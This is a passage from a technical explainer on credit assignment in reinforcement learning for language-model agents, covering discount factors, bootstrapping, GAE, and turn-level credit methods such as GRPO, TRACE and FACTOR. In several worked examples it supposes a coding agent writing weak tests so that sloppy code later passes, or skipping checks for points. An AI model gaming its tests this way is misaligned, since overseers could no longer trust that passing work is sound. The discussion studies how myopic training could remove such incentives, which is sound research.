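Shrinking the step causes the opposite problem. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, studied agents that control a continuous physical system and hold each action for a time δt. An action can affect the return only through the reward it earns during δt and the change it makes to the state. Both shrink in proportion to δt, so

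Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

The last term is at most a constant times δt in size. As δt approaches zero, every action's value approaches the value of the state, so in the limit Q no longer contains information about which action is best.

Suppose steering the wrong way for a full second lowers a car's expected score from 100 to 99. At 50 actions a second, one wrong action lowers it by only about 0.02. An error of 0.1 in the network's estimates would hide the effect of the single action but not that of the full second. Random exploration fails for a similar reason. Occasional random actions largely cancel out when each lasts only a fiftieth of a second.

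Tallec and colleagues solved the first problem by learning V and the rescaled advantage (Q − V)/δt separately, since the rescaled advantage stays a useful size as δt shrinks. They compared their method with DDPG, a standard algorithm, on five simulated control tasks. They adjusted DDPG's discount factor so that shorter steps would not shorten its horizon. With small steps, DDPG got worse on two tasks and became more erratic on a third. The new method still performed well with small steps on three tasks, while its results on the other two were noisy or unclear.

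The proof assumes that values change smoothly as the state changes. Tallec and colleagues acknowledge that this fails even in some physical systems, such as a pendulum on the boundary between needing an extra swing and not. The assumption fits text poorly, because a single token can turn "keep the file" into "delete the file". Still, most tokens matter very little. If the coding agent starts with a 50% chance of success and succeeds, its chance has risen by 50 percentage points over the episode, an average of 8 points per block, 0.4 per turn and 0.0002 per token. A value network for token steps has to find the few tokens that mattered among many thousands whose effects are smaller than its errors.

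### Who draws the boundary

The environment partly determines what counts as one step. A robot's cameras and motors limit how short its steps can be, and the turn is a natural unit for language-model agents because a computer runs only complete commands.

Designers set some step lengths themselves, often by trial and error. Both Q-chunking papers use a fixed chunk length throughout a task and list this as a limitation, because the best length may change from one situation to the next.

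The agent can also set the boundary itself. *HiPER* (2026) trains language-model agents to spend several turns on a subgoal, such as finding the cause of a fault. At each turn the agent either keeps its current subgoal or switches to a new one, and the turns between two switches form a block. The coding agent's six blocks could then vary in length, with a short one for a simple repair and a long one for a difficult search.

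Agents also have some control over turn boundaries, since they decide how much to put into each call. Suppose γ is 0.99 per turn and the coding agent earns a reward of 1 for success. Discounted over 120 turns, that reward is worth 0.30 at the start. If the agent packs two commands into each call and finishes in 60 turns, the reward is worth 0.55, even though the job takes the same number of tokens and the same amount of time. Training would then favour larger calls, even when the agent would do better to read the first result before issuing the second command.

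## How far reward credit reaches

The discount factor in that example favours short episodes, and it also helps determine how late a reward can come and still reinforce an action. It is the most common of several settings that do this. Some of them change which behaviour training favours, while others change only how the training program estimates the value of that behaviour. People use the word "horizon" for both kinds.

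### Discounting

Discounting gives a reward that arrives k steps after an action a weight of γᵏ:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Two numbers summarize how quickly these weights shrink. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, so people say that this γ gives a horizon of about 100 steps. The half-life is the delay after which a reward counts half as much:

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln γ

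At γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 steps, but credit doesn't stop at a fixed distance. A reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight. Other conventions give different figures for the same γ. The formula that Hilton and colleagues used for their digit experiments gives a "horizon length" of 199.

Both numbers are in steps, so how many minutes they cover depends on what the developers treat as a step. The table uses γ = 0.99 for the coding agent.

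| Step | 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life | Weight of the final test result for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 seconds | 2 seconds | Practically 0 |
| Turn | 100 minutes | 69 minutes | 0.30 |
| Block | 33 hours | 23 hours | 0.95 |

When each token counts as a step, discounting removes more than 99.99% of the final test result's weight for tokens generated more than 30 seconds before the end of a two-hour episode, whereas the same γ barely discounts the result when each block counts as a step. Readers can therefore learn little about the credit horizon from a reported "γ = 0.99" unless the step is also reported.

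As with options, combining k small steps into one changes the discount factor from γ to γᵏ. The coding agent's discount factor of 0.99 per turn is therefore about 0.82 per block and 0.99 to the power 1/2,000, or about 0.999995, per token. The half-life is 69 minutes in all three cases. The other measure rises from 100 minutes with turns to 110 with blocks because it gives the whole first step full weight.

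Discounting changes which behaviour is best. Suppose the coding agent could use its first call for a careful redesign that loses 0.2 points immediately and adds 0.5 points to the final test score. Without discounting, the redesign gains 0.3 points. At γ = 0.99 per turn, the later benefit is worth 0.15 points at the first call, less than the 0.2 lost, so training discourages the redesign. Developers often accept this distortion because distant rewards also add noise, as the digit experiments showed.

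### Cut-offs

A cut-off is blunter. The training program adds up the next h rewards and ignores the rest:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₕ₋₁

If h is 20 calls and the only reward is the test result after call 120, the last 20 calls get full credit for it and the first 100 get none. Setting h to 1 is the same as setting γ to 0 and gives the myopic optimization that MONA builds on.

The cut-off in the formula moves with the action. Developers can also place cut-offs at fixed points, such as the end of each block. The first call in a block then has a credit horizon of 20 minutes and the last has one minute, so neighbouring calls on either side of a boundary can receive very different credit.

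### Bootstrapping on a four-state chain

A method can use one reward at a time and still have a long credit horizon. For example, a task might have four states in a row, A, B, C and D. At A, the agent can either take a reward of 0.5 and stop, or move to B for no reward. Moving from B to C and from C to D also earns no reward. Leaving D earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

The training program starts with an estimate of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies the one-step update

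V(s) ← r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for leaving state s and s′ is the next state. This is bootstrapping, because V(s′) is itself only an estimate. The table shows what happens at γ = 0.9 when each pass updates every state from the previous pass's estimates.

| Passes | Moving on from A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of D | Choice at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Take 0.5 |
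| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Take 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Take 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | Take 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | Move on |

Each update uses at most one actual reward, but after four passes the reward at D determines what the agent does at A. A myopic agent, with γ = 0, would take the 0.5 points no matter how long it trained. "One-step" describes how far the reward's influence moves in a single update, and repeated updates move it further.

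The same thing can happen in the coding agent's training. Suppose a value network estimates the agent's chance of success at 50% before call 5. At call 5, the agent writes weak tests. The network has learned from earlier attempts that sloppy code usually passes such tests, so its estimate rises to 80%. The one-step estimate of the advantage of call 5 is the immediate reward plus the change in value, or 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. Training reinforces writing the weak tests immediately, 13 calls before the code that exploits them exists. A developer who chose one-step updates to remove the incentive for such schemes would therefore not succeed.

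### n-step returns and generalized advantage estimation

The multi-step update that served as a comparison for Q-chunking relies on an n-step return. In terms of state values, this is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

This formula differs from a discounted cut-off only in its last term, which lets rewards after step n count. With n = 2, the chain needs two passes instead of four. A large n reduces the effect of any errors in the value estimates, but makes learning depend more on the rewards of a single attempt, which may be unrepresentative.

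Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, blends all the values of n. It starts from the one-step surprise, the amount by which things turned out better than the value network expected:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage estimate is then a weighted sum of this surprise and all later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first term remains, which is the one-step estimate from the weak-tests example. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the full discounted return minus V(sₜ).

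The effect of λ depends on how accurate the value network is. For example, suppose the coding agent succeeds, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 at the end. If the network predicts a 50% chance of success throughout, the only nonzero temporal-difference error is +0.5, at call 120. With λ = 0.95, call 120 gets an advantage of 0.5, call 100 gets 0.18 and call 1 gets 0.001. With λ = 1, all 120 calls get 0.5, as in methods that give every call in an episode the same advantage. If the network has instead learned to tell good positions from bad ones, its prediction rises when the agent makes the decisive call, and that call gets credit directly from the rise, whatever λ is.

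So λ and n affect how the training program estimates an action's value, while γ and a cut-off without bootstrapping affect the value itself. The table shows the difference for a reward of 1 that arrives 60 calls after the action that caused it.

| Setting | What the reward counts for directly | What it counts for once the value estimates are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 per call, full return | 0.55 | 0.55 |
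| Cut-off at 20 calls, no bootstrapping | 0 | 0 |
| 20-step return, γ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GAE with λ = 0.95, γ = 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the training objective gives late rewards less weight or none, so better value estimates can't lengthen the credit horizon. In the last two rows, the value network supplies the missing weight on late rewards, so a poor network can still leave the agent behaving as though its credit horizon were short.

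### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, relied heavily on its value network. A game lasts about 45 minutes. The system acted every 0.133 seconds, which made roughly 20,000 steps per game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, converted the discount factor into game time with

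H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds per step. A horizon of 180 seconds corresponds to a γ of about 0.9993, and one of 12 minutes to about 0.9998. Those two values look almost the same, but the second gives a horizon four times as long.

To test the effect, the researchers took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer ones. They then measured how often each resulting agent beat the original. The win rate rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though each increase helped less than the one before. They also continued training at 180 seconds for comparison, so the extra training doesn't explain the whole gain.

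A second training run suggests that most of the benefit came early in that range. Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch with the final version of their code, raising the horizon from 3 to 6 minutes. It won over 98% of its games against the original OpenAI Five, whose horizon had gone up to 14 minutes. They concluded that raising the horizon from 6 to 14 minutes had not mattered in the end.

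None of these horizons matches the length of play that the training program used at one time. The machines that played the games sent data in segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds. Because λ was 0.95, the direct part of each advantage estimate came mostly from the next 20 steps, less than 3 seconds. A reward six minutes away could affect an action only through the value network, which had to pass the information back across at least ten segments.

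The experiment shows that a γ with a longer reach produced better play, but not how far back training could assign credit to a particular decision. Berner and colleagues took the higher win rates to mean that it could do so accurately over 6 to 12 minutes. That may be too strong, because the agent also received rewards for gathering resources and other intermediate successes, so many good decisions brought rewards long before the end of the game.

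### The reach that a task requires

To know whether a credit horizon of 12 minutes is enough, one needs to know how long good decisions take to pay off. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, propose a measure of this. Let a* be the best action in some situation, judged by the full return, and let Gₙ(a) be the expected sum of the next n rewards if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. The credit-assignment length of the situation is

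the smallest n for which Gₙ(a*) > Gₙ(a) for every worse action a

The credit-assignment length in a given situation is the shortest cut-off that would pick out the right action. A policy's credit-assignment length is the largest value among all the situations it meets. A task's is the smallest value among its optimal policies.

In the four-state chain, the length at A is 4, because moving on earns nothing until the fourth reward. The one-step updates also needed four passes. Ni and colleagues note that the length is the number of one-step updates, applied backwards from the reward, needed to get the choice right.

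The coding agent's 120 calls can have very different credit-assignment lengths:

| Version of the job | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|
| 120 unrelated files, each scored at once | 1 call |
| The same, but renaming a function in file 3 breaks file 90 | 88 calls |
| One test result after the last call | 120 calls |

The second row assumes that file 3 initially gets the same score with or without the renaming. The figure in the third row would be 6 if each block counted as one step. The episode lasts two hours in all three versions. When Ni and colleagues estimated these lengths for existing benchmarks, they also found that long episodes don't always require long credit assignment. One group of simulated robot tasks has episodes of 1,000 steps, but rewards are so frequent that the tasks need only short credit assignment.

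A cut-off longer than the credit-assignment length can still pick the wrong action. If the best action earns +1, −3 and +3 over three steps while the alternative earns nothing, a cut-off of one step picks the right action, a cut-off of two picks the wrong one, and a cut-off of three is right again. Ni and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition ignores noise in intermediate rewards, which can make a task much harder to learn, and that no program yet calculates the length for an arbitrary task.

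### Memory without credit

Ni and colleagues used their definition to test a popular explanation for the success of transformers in reinforcement learning. A transformer can use a long history, which might help an agent remember an early observation when it needs it, or learn which early action caused a late reward.

Two mazes separate memory from credit assignment. Both have a long corridor that ends in a junction, with a prize on one side and a sign near the start that shows which side. In the passive maze, the agent begins at the sign and sees it without doing anything. It then has to walk the length of the corridor, remember the sign and turn toward the prize. The agent receives a small penalty for every step on which it falls behind schedule, so walking correctly has a credit-assignment length of 1, while the memory has to span the whole episode.

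In the active maze, the agent begins one step to the right of the sign and has to step left to read it. That step brings no penalty or reward. Its only benefit is a better choice at the junction, so the credit-assignment length is the whole episode too. An agent that never reads the sign can guess, which earns 0.5 on average instead of 1.

The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads its history one item at a time into a fixed-size memory. In the passive maze, the transformers succeeded at every length up to 1,500 steps, while the LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both designs failed at 250 steps. The passive maze had shown that the transformers could remember a sign for much longer than that, and their scores in the active maze showed that they reached the junction. But they had not learned that the first step left was worth taking.

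Transformers did have an advantage at moderate lengths, around 100 steps. Extra layers helped up to about that point in the active maze, and up to 120 steps in a game where the agent must collect a key long before it reaches a door. Beyond those lengths, four layers were no better than two.

These networks had a context of 1,500 steps but a credit horizon of fewer than 250, so a model's long context is no evidence of a long credit horizon. The networks were small and trained from scratch with methods that depend on bootstrapping, so the result doesn't show that a large language model trained on full returns would fail in the same way.

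### How errors build up

Bootstrapping can in principle carry a reward back over any distance, but each update copies the errors in one estimate into the next. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of these errors with an artificial combination lock. The lock has two buttons and a row of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point for every press until the lock opens, so it has to learn the right button for every state.

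The researchers compared one-step updates with 64-step updates, using γ = 1 for both. The best policy is the same either way, but in the longest lock, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,000 estimates with one-step updates and only 64 with 64-step updates. If every estimate added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error at the start would be about 41 points in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

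As the lock got longer, the success rate fell faster with one-step updates. Both methods matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step value estimates were much less accurate, and their errors grew with distance from the goal. The problem would not have shown up in the training error. Bigger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

The stored data in this test suited the longer updates. Each 64-step segment contained either only correct presses or only wrong ones, so the agent never had to judge a good first press by the bad ones that followed it. The robot-arm experiments with action chunks showed that ordinary data can cause this error in n-step updates.

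Park and colleagues then tested four standard methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks: arranging eight cubes, solving two button puzzles and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned only from stored data of a scripted robot moving cubes, pressing buttons or walking around at random. The largest datasets had a billion transitions (single steps from one state to the next), a thousand times more than is usual in this research. Even with this much data, none of the methods solved all the tasks, and all four scored zero on the cubes. Making one method's networks 35 times larger did not fix this.

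The paper's method, SHARSA, combines longer updates with a two-level policy. The upper level proposes 32 subgoals, each 25 or 50 steps ahead depending on the task, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The lower level imitates the stored actions that led to such subgoals. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses value estimates to choose among the lower level's actions. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with a billion transitions for the first three tasks and 100 million for the maze.

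| Method | Eight cubes | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, one-step updates | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| Same method, 25- or 50-step updates | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Two-level imitation, no value estimates | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

The second row changes only the length of the updates, which produced large gains on three tasks. This didn't help on the cubes, but splitting the policy into two levels did. Park and colleagues' explanation is that even with perfect values, a single network has to learn which small movement serves a goal hundreds of steps away, and a nearby subgoal makes that easier. SHARSA did best on the puzzles but not on the other two tasks, and its score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the dataset grew from 100 million transitions to a billion.

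"Horizon reduction" is a confusing name for these longer updates. They use more real rewards at a time, which reduces the number of estimates between an action and its distant reward. They don't change γ, so late rewards count for as much as before. Training on full returns is the limiting case, with no later estimates, which removes the build-up of errors but leaves all the noise of a long episode.

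### What short segments leave out

Other methods called horizon reduction do shorten the credit horizon. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) study learners that can access only H-step segments or add up only H rewards. They construct three small problems in which such a learner cannot reliably find the best policy, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

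In the first problem, the agent chooses left or right at the start and then passes through a series of steps that look the same either way. The only reward comes at the end, where one choice earns 1 point and the other earns nothing. If every training segment begins after the choice and stops before the reward, the data for the two choices are identical. The third problem is similar, except that the two paths pass through different states, which look the same in the learner's simplified description.

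The second problem involves a learner with a cut-off. In a version adapted to the coding agent, the agent can skip a check at each of its 120 calls and gain 1 point each time, but it loses 200 points at a final review if it skipped any. Skipping every check earns 120 − 200 = −80 points, and skipping none earns 0. With a cut-off of 20 calls, the penalty never counts against the first 100 calls, so the agent learns to skip checks for most of the episode.

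Nidadala and Guthi propose a general condition for safety, called H-sufficiency, which requires that no policy with a worse full return produce the same segments as the best policy. As they define it, this condition covers the first and third problems but not the second. In the second problem, the skipped checks are visible in the segments, but the learner fails because it adds up too few rewards. Developers therefore also have to make sure that the shortened objective ranks policies in the same order as the full one.

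The paper includes n-step returns among the truncated objectives and cites Park and colleagues as an example, but their updates bootstrap. If the coding agent's training also bootstrapped, the value of every state with a skipped check would come to include the 200-point penalty, and a 20-call return would discourage the first skip. The four-state chain shows that even single steps are enough to find the best policy, provided the data cover every step and each state's description contains everything that matters later.

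The second proviso is serious for language-model agents, because the summary after a block may leave out a function that the coding agent renamed at call 3. If the value network reads only the summary, its estimate at the start of the second block is the same whether or not the agent renamed the function. The penalty at call 90 then can't propagate back past that point, however many updates the developers run. A full return avoids this problem because it is computed from the full log.

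Developers who want to keep bootstrapping can give the value network more information than the agent has, since only the training program uses the network's estimates. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system, by giving the value network parts of the game that were hidden from the agent. Berner and colleagues report that this improved training.

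## How credit is divided among turns and tokens

A full return assigns credit to every action in an episode, but it doesn't distinguish useful actions from useless ones. If the coding agent finds a fault at call 40, wastes calls 41 to 60 and repairs the fault at call 110, the final test result reinforces all these calls equally. Many recent training methods try to give such calls different amounts of credit.

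These methods raise the credit resolution, which is how finely training divides credit among blocks, turns or tokens. Credit resolution is separate from the credit horizon. A training program could give each of the episode's 240,000 tokens its own credit and still base all of that credit on a test result two hours later. Another could give all 2,000 tokens of a call the same credit and ignore everything after that call. Only the second program is myopic, although it divides credit more coarsely.

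### GRPO: one number for the whole attempt

The usual starting point is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the method used in the turn-limit experiments. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a way of training without a value network. The advantage of attempt i depends on how its reward Rᵢ compares with those of the whole group of attempts:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

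Every token the model wrote in attempt i gets this advantage.

Suppose the coding agent attempts its job 8 times and passes the final tests in 3. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each token in a successful attempt gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each token in a failed attempt gets about −0.77. All 240,000 tokens in a successful attempt get +1.29, including those in the 20 wasted calls. In a failed attempt, each token in a call that found the fault gets −0.77, the same as each token in the call that broke the code.

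Tokens with equal advantages can still influence the model unequally. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over attempts, so a token in a 60,000-token attempt counts four times as much as one in a 240,000-token attempt. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most software libraries now average over all tokens at once. Every token then counts the same, so longer attempts have more influence in total.

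Dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger when the rewards in a group vary little, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If only 1 of the 8 attempts succeeds, its tokens get an advantage of +2.65. If all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from 16 hours of work. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, note that groups with no successes are common early in training on long tasks. They replay the first part of a successful attempt and let the agent continue from there, which makes it more likely that some attempts succeed.

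### More scores, same reach

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. The training program normalizes the scores, then gives each token the sum for its own step and all later steps. The table applies this rule to the coding agent's six blocks, with invented scores.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
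| Normalized score of the block | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Credit for each of its tokens | +1.3 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Block 2 scored −0.2, but its tokens get +0.8 because later blocks went well. Credit now differs from block to block and still reaches from the last block back to the first. Myopic optimization could use the same six scores but would give each block only its own, so the tokens of block 2 would get −0.2. The signal is equally dense in both cases, but the credit horizon is longer when the training program adds in the later scores.

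### Measuring progress towards a known answer

Scores for single turns are hard to obtain because most environments don't measure partial progress. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to score the turns of agents that search documents to answer a question. After each tool call, the training program gives the transcript so far to a frozen copy of the original model and computes how likely that copy is to produce the known right answer. A call that finds good evidence raises this probability.

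Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after call k, plus a small constant. It shrinks as the answer becomes more likely. The credit for call k is

δₖ = ln( dₖ₋₁ / dₖ )

A call that halves the gap receives a credit of 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. A redundant call receives 0, and a call that makes the right answer less likely receives a negative credit. Over the episode, these credits add up to ln(d₀ / d_T), where d₀ is the initial gap and d_T is the gap after the last call, so the agent can't increase the total by adding unnecessary calls.

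A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes more likely when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own δ and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Suppose a search leaves d at 4, opening a page cuts it to 1, and the call after that changes nothing. Opening the page has a δ of 1.39, so the search gets (0.8 × 1.39) / 2.44, or 0.45.

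TRACE multiplies this number by 0.2 and adds it to the GRPO advantage. If the attempt failed, in a group with 3 successes out of 8, the search's advantage is −0.77 + 0.09 = −0.68. Training still discourages the useful search, but slightly less than with GRPO alone. The turn credit matters more when all 8 attempts fail, because the GRPO advantage is then zero.

Tao and colleagues tested two models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents. Qwen3-4B scored 35.6% with TRACE and 30.0% with GRPO, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO. Across four search benchmarks, the average rose from 29.5% to 34.0% for the small model and from 32.5% to 38.1% for the large one. The longest look-ahead they tried cut the small model's BrowseComp-Plus score to 28.9%, perhaps because it credited calls for progress they contributed little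 to.

The method relies on a short answer that the developers know in advance. Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for a coding agent, whose correct output may be a patch to several files.

### Comparing attempts with one another

Attempts at the same task often reach the same situation, and their later results are evidence of which choice was better there. GiGPO, a method from 2025, groups turns that begin with an identical observation and compares the rewards that followed. If five of the coding agent's eight attempts run the tests and see the same error message, GiGPO compares the next call in each of those five, and also compares all eight attempts as wholes.

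*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or GACA, varies the balance between the two comparisons from turn to turn:

credit = (1 − w) × episode credit + w × step credit

w = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

Here c measures how surprising the response was under the model's own token probabilities, relative to the average response in that attempt. An average response has a w of 0.75, and one twice as surprising has a w of 1. The idea is that the model had real alternatives at surprising turns, so its choice may have mattered more. To check this, the researchers sampled new responses at 64 turns. Two samples led to different actions 18% of the time at the more surprising turns and 10% at the less surprising ones.

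Suppose a call in a successful attempt has an episode credit of +1.29 but a step credit of −0.40. If the call has average surprise, its total credit is +0.02. If its surprise is twice the average, its total credit is −0.40, so training discourages the poor call even though the attempt succeeded.

Both parts of the mixture depend on the final outcome. The step credit uses the discounted sum of all later rewards (γ = 0.95 per turn), and in these tasks the main reward comes at the end.

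On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, models trained with GACA succeeded 96.9% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 98.2% at 7 billion, against 72.8% and 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 81.0% and 83.6%, against 56.8% and 66.1%. But the GRPO results come from another paper with its own training set-up, and GACA's ALFWorld scores come from the best checkpoint of each run.

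The paper's own controlled test on ALFWorld, with the smaller model, is a better measure of the gain. The success rate was 85.9% with episode credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone, 93.1% with an equal mixture, and 96.9% with the adaptive mixture. When the researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the turns of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%. So most of the improvement came from combining the two kinds of credit, and the choice of turns added a few points.

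Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, ask the agent which turns mattered. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The training program then multiplies the GRPO advantage of each cited turn by a weight:

- In a successful attempt, the weight is normally above 1. It is higher still if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, but it drops to 1 if a failed attempt cites one too.
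- In a failed attempt, the weight is normally 1. Early in training it is higher for turns that at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite, which strengthens the penalty.

With a weight of 1.5, a cited call in the coding agent's successful attempt would get +1.94 instead of +1.29. The weights are always positive, so they can't turn a penalty into a reward. A useful call in a failed attempt still gets a penalty of at least 0.77.

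On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 40.6% with Qwen3-8B and 47.0% with Qwen3-32B, compared with 27.7% and 33.3% for GRPO. Some of this gain comes from the summaries, because a method that also trained the agent to summarize but gave every turn the same credit scored 32.1% and 36.9%. The test set had only 83 questions.

The same experiments show that finer credit can make an agent worse. GiGPO beat GRPO with the 32B model but did slightly worse than GRPO with the 8B model. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, a third model scored 13.3% with GiGPO and 34.3% with GRPO.

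In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make attempts branch from shared beginnings instead of waiting for attempts to coincide. They credit a turn by how the outcomes on its branch differ from those on the parent and sibling branches.

### Estimating the chance of success

Changes in a value network's estimates can also serve as turn-level credit. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these changes in a method called FACTOR, which sets each action's credit before dividing it among the action's tokens.

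FACTOR makes the credits of all actions add up exactly to the advantage of the whole attempt. On ALFWorld, its starting estimate is the success rate of the other attempts in the group. For a successful attempt in a group with 3 successes out of 8, the starting estimate is 2/7, or 0.29, so the whole attempt's advantage is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. Suppose the attempt has three actions, and the network estimates a 60% chance of success after the first and 40% after the second. The actions then get credits of +0.31 (0.60 − 0.29), −0.20 (0.40 − 0.60) and +0.60 (1 − 0.40), which add up to 0.71.

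To keep the estimates accurate, the researchers restored the environment to two intermediate points and let the agent continue four times from each. The resulting credits had the same sign as a more thorough independent estimate 84% of the time.

FACTOR then shows a copy of the model how the environment responded to the action. If the action has positive credit, tokens that look more likely in hindsight get a larger share. The shares must average 1, so the three tokens of an action with a credit of +0.60 might get 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The training program also averages within each action before averaging across actions, so a long command doesn't count more than a short one.

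The unequal shares apply only from step 11 to step 49 of a 150-step training run, and never to reasoning tokens, which get the advantage of the whole attempt.

The table shows percentage success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments. SERL is an earlier method that also reweights tokens in hindsight but starts from a single advantage for the whole attempt.

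| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4 | 64.3 | 35.5 |
| SERL | 89.8 | 80.0 | 44.7 |
| FACTOR | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |

SERL already achieved most of FACTOR's improvement over GRPO. Giving all actions equal credit lowered FACTOR's performance by 1.9 to 3.5 points. FACTOR needs 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL, and an environment that developers can restore to an earlier state.

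In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply generalized advantage estimation across turns, with a λ of 0.8, and then separately within each turn, with a λ of 0.95. They separate the two levels because, in one of their training runs, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the value network's estimates within an attempt. By the 1/(1 − λ) rule, a λ of 0.8 spans about 5 turns and a λ of 0.95 about 20 tokens. The within-turn calculation moves credit between tokens but leaves the turn's average unchanged.

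Neither span is the credit horizon, because the researchers train the value network directly on the final reward.

On BrowseComp-Plus, the method scored 48.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 50.3% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 39.3% and 41.8% for GRPO. When credit was not divided within turns, the smaller model scored 41.8%. The method also limits how far each update can change the probability of a whole turn, rather than of each token. With per-token limits, the smaller model scored 45.7%.

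These methods can't be ranked by comparing scores from different papers. With a Qwen3-4B model, GRPO alone scored 30.0% in Tao and colleagues' experiments and 39.3% in Ren and colleagues'. That difference is larger than the gain from either new method.

### Dense credit and the final outcome

Finer credit assignment can strengthen the incentives that myopic optimization is meant to remove. In the weak-tests example, GRPO reinforces call 5 along with every other call in a successful attempt. A method like FACTOR could give call 5 a separate credit of +0.3, the amount by which the weak tests raised the value network's estimate. Training would then specifically reinforce the action that set up the scheme.

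Most methods in this field depend on the outcome by definition. Zhang's survey counts 56 core methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, and it includes only methods that change how training assigns a signal derived from the outcome.

Some turn-level signals can be computed without the attempt's outcome. TRACE measures the probability of the right answer, while *AgentOPSD* (2026) compares the probabilities that the agent and a teacher model with extra information assign to the agent's output. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies a judge model that scores each action from the history and the tool's response. But TRACE and the judge-based method add their turn-level scores to an outcome advantage that every turn shares, so the final reward still affects the credit given to the first call. To make the training myopic, developers would have to remove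 that shared advantage and any credit from later turns, leaving each step with only its own score or an overseer's approval.

In the table, the last column shows what task credit each method would still assign if the final reward were missing.

| Method | Resolution | Source of the finer signal | Reach | Credit left without the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole attempt | None | Whole episode | None |
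| GRPO with step rewards | Reasoning step | A reward model's score for each step | Whole episode | The step scores |
| TRACE | Turn | A frozen model's probability of the right answer | Whole episode | Progress over the current call and the next two |
| GACA | Turn | Later rewards in attempts with the same observation | Whole episode | None |
| Self-Credit | Turn | The agent's citations, checked against other attempts | Whole episode | None |
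| FACTOR | Token for commands, whole attempt for reasoning | Value estimates, then hindsight about tokens | Whole episode | None |
| Multiscale policy optimization | Token | A value network trained on the final reward | Whole episode | None |

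## How far ahead the agent plans

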